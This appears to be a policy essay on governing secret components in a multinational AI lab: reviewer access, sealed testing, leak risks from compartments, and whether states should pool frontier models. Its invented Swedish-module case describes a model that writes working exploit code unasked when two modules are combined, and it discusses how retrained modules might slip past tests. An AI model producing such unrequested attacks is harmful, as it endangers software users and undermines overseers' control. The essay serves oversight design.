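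A small team with full access would be best at finding problems. The lab's founding agreement could name the team as a permitted recipient, so that nobody could invoke the third-party rule against it, and could require that records go directly to the team, as centrifuge suppliers' records go to the American regulator. The difficulty is that reviewers may later work elsewhere, and an engineer who has read five countries' training methods would be a great asset to any national AI programme. The lab could forbid reviewers from joining such a programme for several years, but it would have to pay them well to accept that.

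The owner of the records would also want a say in who reads them. A limited veto seems reasonable. The authority might propose ten cleared reviewers and let the owner reject up to three. With an unlimited veto, the owner could reject every reviewer who understood the subject.

Reviewers from the owner's own state add little risk of a leak, since the owner can choose people who already work with its secrets. The owner might therefore be willing to offer its best component, but its partners receive only a certificate. The authority can strengthen this assurance by writing the questions itself and having named reviewers sign each answer. It could also test the reviewers' skill with a practice model that has a hidden fault, but it still wouldn't know whether those who found the fault would report one in their own country's component.

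Even an honest state institute that reviews its own government's module cannot see the other members' secret components, so it may approve a module that becomes dangerous when the lab combines it with another member's. The Paris declaration also calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", and such an institute would hardly qualify as a third party.

Sealed testing requires the least from the owner and works well for repeated checks, because the authority can run the same test on every new version and every approved combination. But the results alone rarely show a reviewer why a module failed.

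If the authority refuses to integrate components it has not examined, their owners have a reason to accept one of the other rules. Refusal works best before training starts, because the lab may be unable to remove a contribution afterwards. A large contributor could press the authority to make an exception, for example by threatening to take back half of the lab's chips unless the authority accepted its module. The founding agreement should therefore require members to supply the chips they promised even if the authority refuses their modules.

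These rules work better together than alone. A lab could put every component through sealed tests and ask the owner's reviewers for signed answers to the authority's questions. It would send in the small team only if the tests raised a concern or if the contribution would blend into the shared weights. No component would enter the joint model until the authority cleared it. Most components would then never need foreign readers, and the owners would know in advance which ones might.

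### A dispute over a secret module

Suppose Sweden offers a joint AI lab a specialist module that finds security flaws in software. Sweden's signals intelligence agency helped train the module, partly on records from a foreign partner. The lab adds the module to a test version of the joint model and can still remove it. The case and its figures are invented.

The authority runs 2,000 sealed test tasks in which the model has to repair a flaw in a program. In 14 of them, the model also writes working code to exploit the flaw without being asked. Without the Swedish module, the model does this in none of 2,000 matching tasks. If the module made no difference, each of the 14 cases would be equally likely to occur in either set, and the probability of all 14 occurring with the module present would be 1/2¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,000. Further tests show that the behaviour appears only when a Spanish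 module for using software tools is also present.

The lab's procedure might work as follows:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they decide or do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Head of the safety authority | Suspends the module |
| Day 5 | The authority's staff | Send Sweden the full test results and a written question |
| Day 15 | Sweden | Answers, or proposes another way to answer |
| Day 25 | A panel of three technical experts | Decides whether Sweden's proposal would settle the question |
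| Day 45 | Sweden | Opens the module to five readers, submits a changed version or withdraws it |

During those 45 days, the lab continues training and using the joint model without the Swedish module, which runs only in a closed test environment. The other members lose the module's help in finding flaws. Sweden could offer them that help directly by running the module on its own computers and returning suggested repairs for its staff to check. Sweden would then be responsible for what the module produced.

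The authority asks only whether training rewarded the module for producing attacks that work, and in what circumstances. Sweden replies that it cannot open the module because the foreign partner has not consented. It offers a certificate from its own reviewers instead.

The founding members agreed on a list of experts for the panel when they set up the lab. Nobody from Sweden, Spain, or a state with a competing module may sit on it. The panel rejects the certificate because the Swedish reviewers have never seen the Spanish module, and the attacks appear only when the two modules work together. It suggests testing several earlier versions of the Swedish module alongside the Spanish one in sealed hardware. The results would show at which stage of training the behaviour began, without revealing the intelligence records. Sweden declines, saying that even this would reveal too much about its method.

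The authority cannot tell whether Sweden is hiding a fault. By the figures in the earlier model, Sweden's expected loss from leaks would be about 10 if it opened the module to five readers, and it would gain 12 from having its best module accepted rather than a weaker one, so a state with those interests would open it. But Sweden might think a leak more likely or more damaging than the model assumes, and it would certainly value its relationship with the foreign partner. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The test results are much stronger evidence, and they are enough to keep the module out.

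Sweden could also retrain the module and submit it again. The authority should use new questions each time and limit the number of attempts. If a single attack fails the module, one that still produced an attack in one task out of a thousand would pass a test of 2,000 tasks about 14 per cent of the time. If Sweden submitted five equally dangerous versions, the chance that at least one would pass is 52 per cent. With two versions it is 25 per cent, which is still too high, so a second attempt should also face a longer test.

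If Sweden does nothing by day 45, the module stays out without a further vote, and nobody has to prove that it is dangerous. Sweden keeps its seat and its access to the joint model but loses the additional licence rights it would have gained by contributing the module. Petropoulos and colleagues would allow the lab to expel a member for deliberate obstruction, but expulsion would be a mistake here. A state that could be expelled for refusing an inspection would be wiser never to offer a sensitive component, or to hide the part that might attract questions.

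Whether the member governments should be able to overrule the authority is a harder question. The proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues gives them ultimate control. One argument for this is that voters can hold ministers to account but not a panel of experts, and the experts may be wrong. However, Sweden would then have a strong reason to vote for another member's module in return for support for its own. It would be better to let the governments dismiss the head of the authority and change the rules for later modules, but not admit a module that had failed under the existing rules.

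The authority needs deadlines too. The module is excluded while the case is open, so a cautious official could in effect reject it by delaying. If the staff have not sent their question by day 5, the panel should take over the case and send Sweden its own question.

Sweden could still connect the module to its own software tools at home. The authority cannot prevent that, but Sweden has received the full results and knows which combination to avoid. Spain needs to know too, because its module was involved. The Paris signatories recognized the value of sharing early signs of serious harm, and a lab could require the authority to warn affected members about a dangerous combination without describing how either part works.

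### The case for secrecy as a safety measure

Some secrecy protects the public as well as the owner. If a component helps a model attack computer networks or design pathogens, every additional person who understands it may help spread that capability. Nobody can make a training method secret again once others know it. Delaying the spread by even several months could give software companies time to repair flaws, or governments time to prepare for misuse.

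Petropoulos and colleagues apply this reasoning in their rules for releasing models. The institution would publish its models openly at first, then license the weights only to qualified companies as the risks grew. At the most dangerous level, it would keep the weights and let customers use the model through its own service. Petropoulos and colleagues want transparency to be the norm, so their support for secrecy at that level is some evidence that it is needed.

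Compartments between members have a similar advantage. Suppose each of a lab's 200 staff has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, a figure invented for illustration. If everyone can read everything, the chance that outsiders obtain the complete recipe for the model is 63 per cent. If the lab instead divides the recipe into five compartments of 40 people each, the chance of some leak is still 63 per cent, but the chance that all five parts leak is only about 0.02 per cent.

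Adding a safety team of five people who may read all five compartments raises the probability that outsiders obtain everything to about 2.5 per cent, or 1 in 40. The safety team is then by far the most likely source of a complete leak. This is a serious argument against full access, even if the team has good intentions.

The lab could reduce the danger of a complete leak by assigning different reviewers to different components and letting only one person see all of them. The probability of a complete leak through that person would be 0.5 per cent. But the reviewers would be less likely to notice that two components were dangerous together, so the lab would have to rely more on sealed tests of combinations. Reviewers could also work at terminals that do not allow copying, which would stop them from taking away billions of weights but not from remembering a clever training method.

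The argument is much stronger for secrecy from outsiders and most of the lab's staff than for secrecy from everyone who might find a fault. An accident can still release a dangerous capability that no reviewer has examined, or a user can discover it by chance. The delay gained through secrecy is also uncertain, because other developers may find the same method independently.

States hide components for profit as well as for safety. A cheaper way of training models is worth hiding for profit alone, although it would also let more people build dangerous models. As a practical test, the authority could ask the owner for its reason in writing and hold it to that reason later. If a state restricted a component as too dangerous to share and then sold it abroad, it would have trouble keeping reviewers out.

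### Whether such a lab should pool frontier work

Others would argue that states which need all these protections should not build frontier models together. A joint model would combine abilities the members had kept apart, and give each of them a system that nobody fully understood. If something went wrong, every member could blame a component it had not been allowed to see. States that trust one another so little could instead train their own models and cooperate on evaluation, incident reports and computing centres.

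The Paris declaration shows that states can agree on some of this without sharing a model. The objection is strongest for contributions that blend into the shared weights.

Supporters of a joint lab reply that most states cannot afford the alternative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some technological independence. Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, although they advised caution about both figures. A country that trained alone might end up with a foreign model whose inner workings it could not examine at all. Its safety regulator could then be worse off than with a joint model that had one sealed module.

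The cost argument justifies sharing computers and money more clearly than it justifies accepting secret methods. A lab can pool computers and money and still require its staff to develop the core model together, with records open to every reviewer. Members could then keep secret modules outside the core, where the lab can remove them. If most members would refuse to join unless their contributions to the core stayed secret, they would do better to share the computing centres and not build the frontier model.
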